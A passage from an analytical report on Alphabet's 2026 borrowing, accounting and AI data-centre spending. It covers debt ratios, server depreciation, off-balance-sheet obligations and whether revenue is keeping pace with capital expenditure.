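Lenders can give the SpaceX shares some value, because the restrictions on them will end and the whole stake was worth $94.1 billion in June. If Alphabet sold it at that price and paid the 21% federal tax on the full amount, it would have about $74 billion left, enough to repay more than half of its debt. However, selling so many shares would probably push the price down. A slump in technology shares could also reduce the stake's value just as investors became less willing to lend to Alphabet or buy its shares.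 A cautious lender would therefore treat the stake as a secondary reserve, less dependable than government bonds.

### Debt compared with profit

Lenders often compare a company's debt with its yearly operating profit before depreciation. Adding back depreciation, which uses no cash in the year the company records it, gives a rough idea of the money available to pay interest and repay debt. (The common measure, EBITDA, also adds back the amortisation of intangible assets such as patents. At Alphabet that came to only $0.5 billion in the first half.)

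In the second quarter Alphabet made an operating profit of $40.8 billion after $7.1 billion of depreciation. Profit before depreciation was therefore $47.9 billion, or $191.5 billion at an annual rate. Debt of $100.2 billion was 0.52 times that annual figure, or a little over six months of profit.

| | Debt ($bn) | Operating profit before depreciation, yearly rate ($bn) | Debt divided by profit |
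|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 48.5 | 184.7 | 0.26 |
| March 2026 | 79.5 | 184.7 | 0.43 |
| June 2026 | 100.2 | 191.5 | 0.52 |
| September 2026 (estimated debt) | 126.9 | 195.8 | 0.65 |
| After the November sales (estimated debt) | 141.6 | 195.8 | 0.72 |

The first two rows both use profit from the first quarter of 2026, so the difference between them comes only from the debt. The last two both use profit from the third quarter.

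A ratio below one is low for almost any large company, but Alphabet's nearly tripled in 11 months. Its debt grew by about $93 billion, while its annualized profit grew by $11 billion.

Including leases raises the June ratio from 0.52 to 0.63. At the end of June Alphabet owed $20.6 billion on leases that had already begun, mostly for data centres, land and offices. Rating agencies generally treat such leases as debt, since a company can't easily stop paying rent on a building it needs. There is less reason to include the mandatory convertible preferred stock, because Alphabet will settle it in shares.

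Operating profit before depreciation also overstates what Alphabet can repay, because it leaves out the cost of replacing servers as they wear out. Rijo reports that Alphabet's depreciation in the third quarter was $8.4 billion, while its capital expenditure was $51.4 billion. The ratio of debt to this profit shows how quickly Alphabet could repay its lenders if it stopped building, but at its present rate of building it has no free cash flow to repay them with.

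### Interest cover

Alphabet recorded $1.8 billion of interest expense in the first half of 2026. Under US accounting rules, it added another $628 million, about a quarter of its total interest, to the cost of assets it was still building. This capitalised interest reduces profit later, through depreciation over the life of the assets.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interest expensed ($m) | 295 | 1,811 |
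| Interest capitalised ($m) | 171 | 628 |
| Total interest ($m) | 466 | 2,439 |
| Operating profit ($m) | 61,877 | 80,466 |
| Operating profit divided by total interest | 133 | 33 |

Interest cover for 2026 would be 44 instead of 33 if it counted only expensed interest. On either measure, it fell steeply but is still very high.

The 2026 total probably includes some interest unrelated to the notes. In July a Stockholm court awarded damages to the price-comparison service PriceRunner in a case against Google, and Alphabet recorded $581 million of interest and costs on the award in its second-quarter accounts. Alphabet did not specify which line contains them, but total interest more than doubled between the first and second quarters, far more than the new notes can explain. If all $581 million is in the interest line, operating profit was 43 times the remaining interest.

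The interest bill will keep growing because most of the notes were outstanding for only part of the half-year. Coupon interest on the notes Alphabet had sold by the end of June comes to about $3.9 billion a year at that date's exchange rates. Alphabet has since sold another $43.6 billion of notes. If their average coupon is 5.5%, they would add $2.4 billion, bringing the total to about $6.3 billion a year. Operating profit at the third-quarter rate would cover that about 26 times.

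Alphabet also earns interest. Its holdings brought in $2.8 billion in the first half, more than the full $2.4 billion bill.

### How rising share prices flatter the debt-to-equity ratio

Another common ratio divides debt by shareholders' equity, which is a company's assets minus everything it owes. Alphabet's ratio rose from 12% in December to 17% in March. It then fell to 16% in June, even though the company had added more than $20 billion of debt since March.

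The June share sale explains part of the drop. The rest comes from unrealised gains, which are increases in the value of investments that Alphabet still owns. Most of its private holdings have no market price, so it normally changes their recorded value when someone pays a different price for the same or similar shares. Suppose it owns 10 million shares in a start-up, recorded at $100 each, and the start-up sells new shares to other investors at $200. Alphabet then records a gain of $1 billion on its whole stake, which raises its profit and equity without bringing in any cash.

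Alphabet's unrealised gains came to $135.1 billion in the first half of 2026, 1.7 times its operating profit. Most of the second-quarter gains came from SpaceX and one private company. 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026) names both Anthropic and SpaceX as sources of those gains.

After tax at 21%, the gains added about $107 billion to equity. Without them, debt would have been 19% of equity in June. Without the gains or the share sale, it would have been 21%. Both ratios are modest, but they rise with each round of borrowing, while the reported ratio makes it look as if borrowing no longer mattered.

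Alphabet recorded a net loss of $8.66 billion on its shareholdings in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The loss reversed about 6% of the first-half gain and lowered net income, but neither the gain nor the loss changed the cash available to pay lenders.

### When the notes fall due

Refinancing risk is the risk that a company with a large debt due in a bad year will have to replace it at a much higher interest rate, or will find no lenders. Alphabet has kept this risk low by borrowing for long periods. The notes it sold in the first half of 2026 had an average maturity of about 16 years.

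| Notes outstanding on 30 June 2026 | Face value ($bn) | Due |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, dollars | 2.0 | 2026 |
| 2020, dollars | 9.0 | 2027–2060 |
| 2025, dollars | 22.5 | 2028–2075 |
| 2025, euros | 15.1 | 2028–2064 |
| 2026, dollars | 20.0 | 2029–2066 |
| 2026, sterling | 7.3 | 2029–2126 |
| 2026, Swiss francs | 3.8 | 2029–2051 |
| 2026, euros | 10.2 | 2030–2063 |
| 2026, Canadian dollars | 6.0 | 2031–2056 |
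| 2026, yen | 3.6 | 2029–2066 |

The total was $101.1 billion, including $1.7 billion of other long-term debt. Probably $20–25 billion of it falls due by the end of 2030, or about $5 billion a year. Alphabet's business produces $5 billion of cash in less than two weeks. Replacing $5 billion of notes at an interest rate two percentage points higher would add $100 million a year in interest. The August and November sales included some two-year notes, which will add to the repayments due in 2028.

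Other long-term debt is a new item this year. Intersect had $1.2 billion of debt when Alphabet bought it, so much of the item probably came with that purchase. If Intersect or another subsidiary owes the debt, its lenders have a claim on that subsidiary's assets ahead of Alphabet's noteholders. The item is less than 2% of the total, so this matters little for now.

Exchange rates now affect the size of Alphabet's debt more, because the share in foreign-currency notes rose from 32% in December to 45% in June. A 10% rise in all those currencies against the dollar would add about $4.6 billion to what Alphabet owes. The company had designated $23.8 billion of the foreign notes, about half, as a hedge of its investments in foreign subsidiaries, whose dollar value would also rise.

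### Dependence on new money

Alphabet needs far less money to refinance old debt than to fund new spending. Only some of the $9.0 billion of notes from 2020 fall due in 2027, but capital expenditure of $300 billion that year could exceed operating cash flow by about $102 billion. If Alphabet could not sell bonds, its building plans would therefore be at risk long before repayment of its existing debt.

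In its second-quarter report, Alphabet added a risk factor on its access to capital markets that was not in its update three months earlier. The company warned that difficulty raising money could increase its costs and "restrict our ability to invest in our business". It also said that its debts, leases, backstops and guarantees, together with dilution from new shares, could harm its financial condition or depress its share price.

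The warning confirms that outside money had become a regular part of Alphabet's plans, and its timing fits the June share sale and the start of the company's programme of gradual sales. It is not evidence that Alphabet expected trouble, because companies list many unlikely dangers in these sections, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. In the same report, Alphabet said it expected its cash, operations and financing together to meet its needs for at least 12 months and for the foreseeable future after that.

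If markets closed for a few months, Alphabet could draw on about $10.4 billion of unused bank credit. It also has a $25 billion commercial paper programme with nothing outstanding, but that is less dependable because investors could refuse to buy the paper. The $155.4 billion of cash and interest-bearing securities it held in June matters much more. That could cover a $102 billion gap for one year, though not for two.

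### The credit rating

Despite all this borrowing, Alphabet still had its Aa2 rating from Moody's as of November. Moody's would have to lower the rating by eight steps before the notes lost investment-grade status, which many funds require of the bonds they buy.

The high rating is consistent with the ratios. Alphabet owes less than a year of operating profit before depreciation, covers its interest many times over and has more cash and interest-bearing securities than debt. A rating is an opinion about whether lenders will be repaid, so spending that disappoints shareholders can leave the rating unchanged as long as the rest of the business earns enough to pay the interest.

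The trend is less comfortable. If Alphabet borrowed the entire $102 billion for 2027, its debt would reach about $244 billion, or 1.2 times operating profit before depreciation at the third-quarter rate. Its net cash, excluding listed shares, would turn into net debt of around $50 billion. That would still be little debt for a company with its profits, but Alphabet would no longer have the cash surplus that reassured the buyers of its first notes. Profit growth would lower the ratio of debt to profit, and further share sales would reduce the need to borrow.

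Lenders could once also count on Alphabet being able to cut its spending. If it had stopped all capital expenditure at the end of September, nine months of operating cash flow at the 2026 rate would have repaid its entire debt. Its supply contracts have since made such a stop much harder, a change that a rating agency would mostly miss if it looked only at the notes. In June, $200.7 billion of Alphabet's purchase commitments and similar obligations were short-term, more than the $185.7 billion of cash its business had produced in the previous 12 months. Data-centre leases that have not yet begun and backstops for other companies would add to the burden if AI demand fell.

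A one-step downgrade would do little immediate damage because nearly all of the notes have fixed coupons. It would mainly make new borrowing more expensive. If it raised the rate on $100 billion of new notes by 0.1 percentage points, Alphabet would pay $100 million more a year. Investors had already asked for a larger increase on the 40-year notes in August, without a downgrade.

### Borrowing by the other hyperscalers

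Oracle and Meta have held bond sales as large as Alphabet's, but the same amount of debt is a greater burden for a less profitable company. A $25 billion sale adds 0.13 to Alphabet's ratio of debt to operating profit before depreciation. At a company with a fifth of Alphabet's profit, it would add 0.64, almost as much as Alphabet's entire ratio at the end of September. Oracle earns a fraction of what Alphabet does, so its $25 billion sale in February was much larger relative to its profit than Alphabet's sale of the same size in August.

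## The charge of "creative accounting"

On 12 February 2026, two days after Alphabet sold its century bond, the trade magazine R&D World published *The gunslinger’s dilemma* (Buntz, 2026), an article on the dangers of the AI spending race. Buntz wrote that Alphabet was "financing its spending with a century bond and creative accounting". Creative accounting usually means using the leeway in accounting rules to make results look better than they are. The phrase often hints at fraud without alleging it.

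Buntz did not say which of Alphabet's practices the phrase referred to. The article's only remark on accounting is about GPUs, the chips that do much of the world's AI computing. Buntz wrote that a top GPU cluster bought in 2026 would be ordinary by 2027 and perhaps obsolete by 2029, but "sits on the balance sheet at six-year depreciation". The remark was about the whole industry, and Buntz cited nothing from Alphabet's accounts.

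Two other passages in Buntz's article come close to the subject. The first describes a Meta campus in Louisiana, funded through a $27 billion joint venture whose debt belongs to a separate company called Beignet Investor LLC, but this is not an Alphabet arrangement. The second explains how suppliers can inflate demand by financing their own customers, which Buntz called a general pattern, "not a claim about any one company's financials".

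Buntz's own forecast is milder than the accusation. His article describes three cases, and he thought the evidence pointed to somewhere between the best and middle ones. In the best case, six-year depreciation is right because older chips move from training AI models to less demanding work. In the middle case, better designs force companies to write down some of their chips. In the worst case, which Buntz linked to warnings from the AI researchers Ilya Sutskever and Yann LeCun, a new approach to AI leaves the chips nearly worthless.

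Depreciation also can't finance anything. A longer useful life for servers raises reported profit, but Alphabet still has to pay the same amount for them. Leases and guarantees fit the accusation better because they can get data centres built without Alphabet borrowing the money itself, but Buntz did not discuss Alphabet's use of them.

### Six years for a server

Alphabet generally depreciates servers and network equipment over six years and buildings over seven to 40 years, according to its 2025 annual report. It charges the same amount each year. It estimated the life of its servers at three years until 2021, then four, and has used six since 2023.

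The 2023 change raised that year's earnings by about $3 billion, according to Elder's Financial Times article *Big tech's $680bn buy-now-book-later problem*. Elder writes that the hyperscalers have been assuming longer lives for their equipment since 2020, and that only Amazon has moved to shorter ones, in 2025.

Alphabet plans to spend $195–205 billion in 2026, about 60% of it (roughly $120 billion) on servers. The effect on profit depends heavily on how long Alphabet expects the servers to last.

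| Useful life | Yearly depreciation on $120bn of servers | Value left in the accounts after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Six years | $20bn | $60bn |
| Four years | $30bn | $30bn |
| Three years | $40bn | none |

The total cost is $120 billion in every case. Assuming a longer useful life moves some of that cost to later years, which matters most when a company is growing quickly. Suppose a company buys $120 billion of servers at the start of every year.

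| Year | Depreciation with a six-year life ($bn) | Four-year life ($bn) | Three-year life ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| 3 | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| 4 | 80 | 120 | 120 |
| 5 | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| 6 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

From the sixth year, the yearly depreciation charge is the same whichever life the company chose. By then, the six-year life has reduced total depreciation by $180 billion compared with a three-year life. Alphabet is in the early years of such a build-up, when the longer life raises reported profit most.

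At the end of June 2026, Alphabet was using technical infrastructure that had cost $247.2 billion, about 60% of it servers and network equipment. Spreading the $148 billion cost of those servers and network equipment over six years gives about $25 billion of depreciation a year. A four-year life would add about $12 billion to the yearly charge, and a three-year life about $25 billion. Those increases equal 8% and 15% of Alphabet's yearly operating profit, estimated by doubling the figure for the first half of 2026. The true effect would differ somewhat, partly because the $148 billion probably includes some old servers that Alphabet has already fully depreciated.

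If Alphabet did shorten its servers' useful life, it would spread their remaining value over the remaining years rather than restate past profits, so profit could drop suddenly. A server that cost $6,000 has $3,000 of value left after three years on a six-year schedule. If Alphabet then cut its life to four years, the whole $3,000 would reduce profit in the next year, instead of $1,000.

None of this changes free cash flow, the debt or the ratio of debt to profit before depreciation.

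### How long AI chips last

Michael Burry is the best-known critic of the six-year life. He estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, according to *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026). Elder quotes him calling the practice "one of the most common frauds of the modern era". The argument is that a chip loses most of its value when a much better one arrives, even if it still works. Elder notes that Nvidia, the leading GPU maker, releases a new chip architecture about every three years.

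Cloud companies have kept their chips much longer than three years. Google Cloud shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch, according to *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026). Microsoft's cloud service retired the V100 after eight years, and both companies kept the older K80 for about seven years.

The chips rarely break, either. Critics often cite a failure rate of 9% a year, which comes from a paper on training Meta's Llama 3 model. Faulty GPUs or their memory interrupted the training 220 times in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 chips. But as Zeoli points out, Meta was counting interruptions, and a restart usually fixes a memory error. The operators of Delta, a US research cluster, counted replacements instead. They replaced six of 1,056 GPUs, an annual rate of 0.36% for one model and 0.82% for a newer one.

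Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, argues that current rental prices for older chips undermine Burry's claim that they lose their value quickly. Rajgopal reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November that software can keep old hardware productive for longer.

These replies are good evidence against a three-year life but weaker evidence for a six-year one. Customers will pay well for an old chip when they can't get a new one, and Alphabet expected to be short of capacity throughout 2026. Rental prices could fall quickly once supply catches up. Companies were also spending far less on replacements in the period the K80, P100 and V100 date from, before the present boom. Rental prices for GPUs are only indirect evidence about Alphabet, which relies heavily on its own TPU chips.

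Rajgopal argues that the fact that a chip still works doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment earns enough. A nine-year-old chip may still bring in some revenue, but very little compared with its first year. Zeoli thinks the hardware lasts longer than either side assumes, but that hyperscalers' profit margins currently look too good because a chip earns most of its money early, while companies spread its cost evenly over its useful life.

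If the earnings from $120 billion of servers declined over six years in the proportions 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, depreciation that matched those earnings would be $34 billion in the first year and $6 billion in the last. Alphabet's method charges $20 billion every year. Even if six years is the right useful life, profit can therefore look too high while the servers are new and too low once they are old.

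US accounting rules let companies depreciate equipment in equal yearly charges and estimate its useful life themselves. Alphabet publishes its estimate and says in general terms that it is based on past performance, expected advances in technology and its own plans for the equipment. It does not publish the age of its servers, how many of them it uses for AI, or how long it has actually kept each type. Elder therefore thinks it is impossible to know why Alphabet is so optimistic. Six years seems defensible to me only as an average across a mixed fleet, and outsiders cannot check whether it is right for the newest AI servers.

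### Equipment not yet in use

Depreciation starts only when equipment is ready for use. At the end of June 2026, Alphabet had $122.8 billion of assets that were not yet ready, such as unfinished data centres and servers awaiting installation. They made up 38% of the net value of its property and equipment. *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026) reports that the total had grown to $145.3 billion by the end of September.

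The rules require this delay, and it makes sense for a building, which doesn't wear out before it opens. It makes less sense for chips, which get closer to being replaced by newer ones even while they sit unused. If a server waits a year for a building or a power connection, its six-year depreciation starts a year late, and Alphabet deducts the last of its cost from profit seven years after buying it.

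If 60% of the June total was servers and network equipment, that equipment alone will add about $12 billion a year to depreciation once it is in use. Alphabet's total depreciation was running at about $28 billion a year in the second quarter. It is already rising. Rijo reports that third-quarter depreciation was 49% higher than a year earlier, while capital expenditure was 114% higher.

Alphabet might also be slow to record a loss if its data centres disappointed. Under US rules, a company first compares the recorded value of a group of assets with the total cash it expects them to bring in, without discounting later payments. Suppose servers recorded at $100 billion are expected to bring in $105 billion, spread evenly over six years. At a discount rate of 8%, that money is worth only about $81 billion today, but the company would record no write-down unless the expected total fell below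 $100 billion.

### Short-lived servers and long bonds

The notes Alphabet sold in February 2026 have an average maturity of 18 years, three times the six years it assumes a server will last. The century bond's term is more than 16 times that assumed life.

If a company borrows $10 billion for 18 years at 5% and spends it all on servers, it pays $500 million of interest a year. To cover the interest and recover the price of the servers within six years, it must earn about $2.2 billion a year from them after electricity and other running costs. If they are useful for only three years, it must earn about $3.8 billion a year. A company that recovers the price can buy new servers or save towards repayment. If it doesn't, it will still owe the $10 billion when the servers are no longer useful, without having earned enough from them to replace them or repay the loan.

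This is a business risk, and Alphabet does not hide it. Its accounts list the useful lives of its equipment and the years its notes fall due. Part of its planned spending is on buildings, which should last far longer than servers.

Long bonds also keep refinancing risk low, and Alphabet can repay them from the rest of its business even if one generation of servers loses money. The danger is that Alphabet might accept slow returns because repayment is far off, even though the equipment will be gone long before then.

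### Obligations outside the reported debt

Alphabet has promised to pay far more than its balance sheet records as debt. The June figures in this table come from Alphabet's second-quarter report, and the September figures come from Sean and Rijo.

| Obligation | December 2025 ($bn) | June 2026 ($bn) | September 2026 ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet commenced | 58.5 | 85.2 | 130.5 |
| Signed data-centre backstops | 16.9 | 43.8 | 48.0 |
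| Energy guarantees | 5.7 | 7.6 | 22.8 |
| Purchase commitments and similar obligations | 149.1 | 811.0 | 924.4 |

The four June figures add up to $948 billion, more than nine times Alphabet's debt of $100.2 billion. But that total mixes rent for buildings still under construction, bills that other companies will probably pay themselves, and orders for goods that suppliers have yet to deliver.

#### Leases not yet commenced

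The leases that have not yet begun are the most like debt. When a lease begins, Alphabet records a liability equal to the present value of the rent and an asset for the right to use the building. Until then, it discloses only the total rent, because the landlord has not yet handed over the building. The leases in the June total begin between 2026 and 2031 and run for up to 26 years.

The future liability will be smaller than the disclosed rent because future payments are discounted. Alphabet owed $21.3 billion on operating leases that had already begun, and recorded a liability of $18.0 billion for them. The same discount would reduce the $85.2 billion to about $72 billion and the September figure to about $110 billion, though longer leases would be discounted more. Even so, the lease liabilities Alphabet records over the next few years could come close to its present debt.

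Alphabet also agreed in June to a short-term lease costing about $5.8 billion, which was due to begin in the third quarter. US rules let companies keep leases of a year or less off the balance sheet.

#### How a backstop works

A backstop is a promise to pay another party's obligations if it defaults. Suppose a developer wants to build a data centre for a young AI company that will pay $200 million a year in rent for 15 years. Banks hesitate to lend to the developer because the tenant may not survive that long. Alphabet promises to pay the rent if the tenant stops, and the banks then lend on better terms because they can rely on Alphabet's credit.

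Alphabet's maximum exposure is $3 billion at the start and falls as the tenant pays, reaching $2 billion after five years. If the tenant then defaults, Alphabet can take over the lease for its own use or sublet the building. If it finds a new tenant at $150 million a year, it loses $50 million a year, or $500 million over the remaining ten years. It loses the full $2 billion only if it has no use for the building and cannot sublet it.

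Sean reports that Alphabet also covers the power bill in some deals. Under certain conditions, it can end a backstop with a single payment, and the other parties may offset part of that payment with cash or shares.

Alphabet treats the data-centre backstops as credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the chance of a default, so it records their estimated value rather than the maximum payment. In June that value was a liability of $815 million, or 1.9% of the $43.8 billion maximum. The liability had grown by $746 million since December, but Alphabet recorded only $77 million of losses on these contracts. Most of the growth therefore probably came from new backstops, not from existing tenants becoming more likely to default.

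The small liability could still understate the risk. AI tenants are most likely to fail together in a slump, when Alphabet would have spare capacity of its own and few companies would want to sublet. Alphabet doesn't name the developers or tenants, so outsiders can't judge how many depend on the same customers or investors.

The energy guarantees work similarly. They help other companies order power equipment with long delivery times, which Alphabet will need for its future energy supply. If Alphabet has to pay, it may receive some of the assets in return.

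#### Purchase commitments

Most of the $811.0 billion is for technical infrastructure and parts for products Alphabet sells. The largest contracts reserve suppliers' production capacity, and Alphabet expects them generally to run through 2030. Some energy contracts run until 2054 and require Alphabet to pay for a minimum amount of power even if it doesn't use that much.

A company does not normally record an order as a liability before the supplier delivers. If it agrees to buy $10 billion of chips next year, it will owe $10 billion when they arrive, but it will also have the chips. Much of the $811.0 billion in commitments will appear in Alphabet's future capital expenditure. Adding the commitments to Alphabet's debt and then deducting forecast capital expenditure from its future cash flow would count much of the same spending twice.

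The commitments still limit Alphabet's choices. They grew more than fivefold in six months and equal more than four years of operating cash flow at the recent rate. If demand for AI falls, Alphabet will have to take chips it doesn't need, resell them or pay to get out of the contracts.

#### Separate companies and related customers

Some of Alphabet's arrangements resemble the Meta venture in Buntz's article. It leases data centres from separate entities, and backs the obligations of others, without including their debts in its accounts. US rules require a company to include such an entity only if it both directs the activities that matter most to the entity's finances and bears most of the gains or losses. Alphabet says it does not direct these entities. It discloses its maximum exposure to them, but not how much they have borrowed.

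Crux AI, Alphabet's computing venture with the investment firm Blackstone, is the clearest example of a supplier supporting its own customer. Alphabet holds a minority stake in the venture. By September, it had also promised a further $27.7 billion of backstops that it had not yet signed, including $10.0 billion for Crux AI, according to Sean. Crux AI is also a customer, with a $16.8 billion contract in Alphabet's backlog of future revenue, Rijo reports. If Crux AI struggled, Alphabet could lose revenue, lose the value of its stake and have to pay under the backstops. The contract is only 3% of the backlog, so it accounts for little of Alphabet's reported demand.

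### Profits from shares in other companies

Alphabet reported $135.9 billion of gains on shares in other companies in the first half of 2026, or 63% of its profit before tax. Almost all were unrealised gains on SpaceX and a private company that Alphabet does not name. 凤凰网's report suggests that company is Anthropic.

Gains on the shares lifted net income in the second quarter to four times its level a year earlier, while operating profit rose by 30%. In the third quarter the shares lost value, and net income fell by 24% even though operating profit again rose by 30%, Xinhua reports. The last row of this table excludes the gains and losses, assuming tax at 21%.

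| $bn | Q2 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported net income | 28.2 | 112.2 | 35.0 | 26.5 |
| Gain or loss on shares, before tax | 1.3 | 99.0 | 10.7 | −8.7 |
| Net income without the gain or loss | 27.2 | 34.0 | 26.5 | 33.3 |

Excluding the effect of the shares, net income grew by about 25% in both quarters. Reported growth was far higher in the second quarter and far lower in the third.

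Alphabet could not simply have left the gains out. US rules require companies to include changes in the price of listed shares in their profit. The rules also permit Alphabet's method of revaluing private holdings, though it has some discretion over which share sales are similar enough to count and how to adjust for the different rights attached to the shares. A single investment round can therefore change its profit by tens of billions of dollars.

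The accounts list the gains separately from operating profit, and the cash flow statement subtracts them. An investor who reads only net income or earnings per share could be badly misled, but reading a few lines further up would prevent that. The larger gap in disclosure is that Alphabet does not name the company that accounts for most of its private holdings.

Alphabet's revenue could also grow without any new money from outside if a company it invests in spends that money on Alphabet's services. Alphabet says it sometimes invests in a company and signs a commercial agreement with it at about the same time, and must then judge whether to account for the two deals separately. It has also promised one private company up to $20 billion of further funding by 2030 if that company reaches certain targets. Alphabet's accounts do not give enough detail to calculate how much of its revenue comes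 from money it invested.

### Discretion, visibility and deception

The evidence does not support an accusation of deception. Deception would mean, for example, that Alphabet hid obligations it had to disclose, or claimed a six-year useful life for its servers while planning to scrap them after three. Buntz offered no evidence of either, and Burry's talk of fraud rests on disagreement with a published estimate. Alphabet's auditor gave its 2025 accounts a clean opinion, which is some reassurance that they follow accounting rules. However, an audit does not prove that a forecast of useful life will come true, and Alphabet's 2026 quarterly figures are unaudited.

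Alphabet uses lawful discretion in ways that raise its present profit, mainly by assuming a six-year life for servers that may earn most of their money in the first few years. The phrase "creative accounting" has some basis if it means only that. But assuming even a four-year life would probably lower operating profit by less than a tenth, and it would not change how much cash Alphabet has to raise.

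The stronger criticism is that Alphabet discloses too little. Investors can see the totals for leases, backstops and commitments, but not which tenants Alphabet is supporting, how likely those tenants are to default, or how much of the promised spending Alphabet could cancel. They also cannot compare the assumed life of AI servers with the age at which Alphabet retires them. A table of servers by type and year of purchase would do much to settle the dispute over depreciation, and a list of the largest backstops by tenant would show where that support is concentrated.

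## Whether revenue is keeping up with the spending

Alphabet's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $127.6 billion, 25% more than a year earlier. Capital expenditure more than doubled over the same period, so it rose from 23% of revenue to 40%. The spending will pay off only if the new equipment earns back its cost plus a return on the money invested.

### The worry in February

When Alphabet forecast $175–185 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, investors worried that it would pay for the data centres long before anyone knew how much they would earn. Song Jin Lee of HSBC and Lale Akoner of eToro pointed to this uncertainty. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, did not give a profit or cash flow target when Mark Shmulik of Bernstein asked about one.

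Debt makes waiting for revenue more expensive because Alphabet owes interest whether or not the equipment is bringing in money. Interest rates have also risen. The ten-year US Treasury yield was about 4.2% when Alphabet sold its February notes, but in October it passed 5.30% and reached its highest level since 2002, according to Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026).

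Alphabet first raised its spending forecast in April, to $180–190 billion, and its shares surged because Google Cloud had grown so fast, according to Capital Brief's *Alphabet shares surge as Google Cloud delivers record revenue growth*. The shares fell in July, when Alphabet raised the forecast again.

### A break-even test

The test below is an illustration with round numbers, not a forecast. Suppose Alphabet spends $200 billion in a year, the midpoint of its current forecast for 2026. It buys $120 billion of servers that last six years and $80 billion of buildings and other equipment that last 20 years on average. Lenders and shareholders together want a return of 8% a year before tax. In the first full year, the equipment then has to bring in

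$120bn / 6 + $80bn / 20 + 8% × $200bn = $40bn

after electricity, staff and other running costs, but before depreciation. Depreciation takes $24 billion of that, so the extra operating profit needed is $16 billion. If Alphabet keeps half of each extra dollar of revenue after running costs, it needs $80 billion of new revenue a year, about a fifth of its total revenue in 2025.

The next table shows how the $40 billion changes with how long the servers last and the cost of capital. Alphabet pays close to 5% on its dollar notes, while 12% might satisfy a shareholder who thinks the spending is risky.

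| Life of servers | 5% cost of capital | 8% | 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | $34bn | $40bn | $48bn |
| Four years | $44bn | $50bn | $58bn |
| Three years | $54bn | $60bn | $68bn |

How long the servers last affects Alphabet's annual costs much more than the interest rate on its debt does. If they lasted three years instead of six, costs would rise by $20 billion a year. A one-percentage-point rise in interest rates would add $2 billion a year, even if Alphabet borrowed the entire $200 billion.

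The test is strictest in the first year, because the capital tied up shrinks as the equipment depreciates. At an 8% rate, a constant income of about $34 billion a year would recover the cost over the same useful lives. Each year of delay before the equipment earns anything raises that figure by another 8%, or $2.7 billion. The increase is larger for chips that become outdated during the delay.

### What Alphabet has earned so far

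Alphabet's operating profit rose 30% in the third quarter of 2026, or about 20% without charges for European Union fines. The company took a $3.5 billion charge in the third quarter of 2025 for a fine over its advertising technology. A year later it took a $1.0 billion charge for two fines under the EU's Digital Markets Act, according to Rijo.

With depreciation also added back, profit rose from about $40.3 billion to $50.0 billion, an annualized increase of almost $39 billion. That nearly equals the $40 billion in the test, but most of it came from equipment Alphabet had bought before 2026. By the same test, the $91.4 billion Alphabet spent in 2025 has to bring in about $18 billion a year. The 2025 spending passes if it produced at least half of the increase, which seems plausible given how short of capacity Alphabet was.

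The 2026 spending needs another $40 billion a year in profit before depreciation, and spending $300 billion in 2027 would need another $60 billion a year. To meet both, Alphabet would have to raise this profit by about half from the third-quarter rate. It has recently grown by about 24% a year, so that would take roughly two more years at the same pace, and nearly all the growth would have to come from the new equipment.

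The test is somewhat harsh because part of the spending replaces old servers, whose earnings are already in the starting figure. It also leaves out the benefit of defensive spending. If Google has to add AI to Search to keep its users, the spending prevents a loss but doesn't produce growth. Shareholders would still be better off than if Alphabet had done nothing, though they would have paid heavily just to maintain earnings.

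### Google Cloud

Cloud is where the return is easiest to see. The first two quarters below come from Alphabet and the third from Xinhua.

| 2026 | Revenue ($bn) | Year earlier ($bn) | Growth | Operating profit ($bn) | Year earlier ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 20.0 | 12.3 | 63% | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Second quarter | 24.8 | 13.6 | 82% | 8.8 | 2.8 |
| Third quarter | 30.7 | 15.2 | 103% | 11.1 | 3.6 |

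Growth sped up in each quarter, and profit grew faster than revenue. *Alphabet postQ* (Kataria, 2026) reports that in the second quarter, Alphabet's total revenue rose 24%, and Cloud beat the average analyst forecasts by 10% for revenue and 26% for profit.

Cloud's profit rose by $7.5 billion in the third quarter, while Alphabet's total operating profit, excluding the fines, rose by about $6.9 billion. The rest of the company therefore earned slightly less than a year earlier. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors, quoted by Gerut, wrote that Cloud had done what it was supposed to do and that "the problem is everything else".

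Cloud's reported results leave out some of the cost of AI. Alphabet develops its most advanced models centrally and reports much of that cost outside Cloud, in a category that also includes corporate overheads. The category's loss grew from $3.4 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $5.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Charging the entire loss to Cloud would be unfair, because Search uses the models too. Even with that charge, Cloud would have gone from a loss of $0.5 billion to a profit of $3.0 billion, so cost allocation can't explain all of its improvement.

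### The backlog

Cloud's backlog of signed contracts grew from $240 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $460 billion in March and $513.9 billion in June. Alphabet's total backlog, nearly all of it Cloud's, grew from $519.5 billion in June to $567.7 billion in September.

A small part of the first-quarter jump may have come from Alphabet starting to include contracts lasting a year or less. The total excludes contracts that customers can cancel, so it is more dependable than a sales forecast. But Alphabet still has to build the capacity to deliver, and customers have to be able to pay.

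In June Alphabet expected to earn just over half of the backlog, about $260 billion, within two years. That averages $32.5 billion a quarter, only slightly more than Cloud's revenue in the third quarter. The contracts signed by June therefore support roughly the present level of sales, and to keep growing quickly over those two years Cloud needs new contracts or customers who use more than they have agreed to buy.

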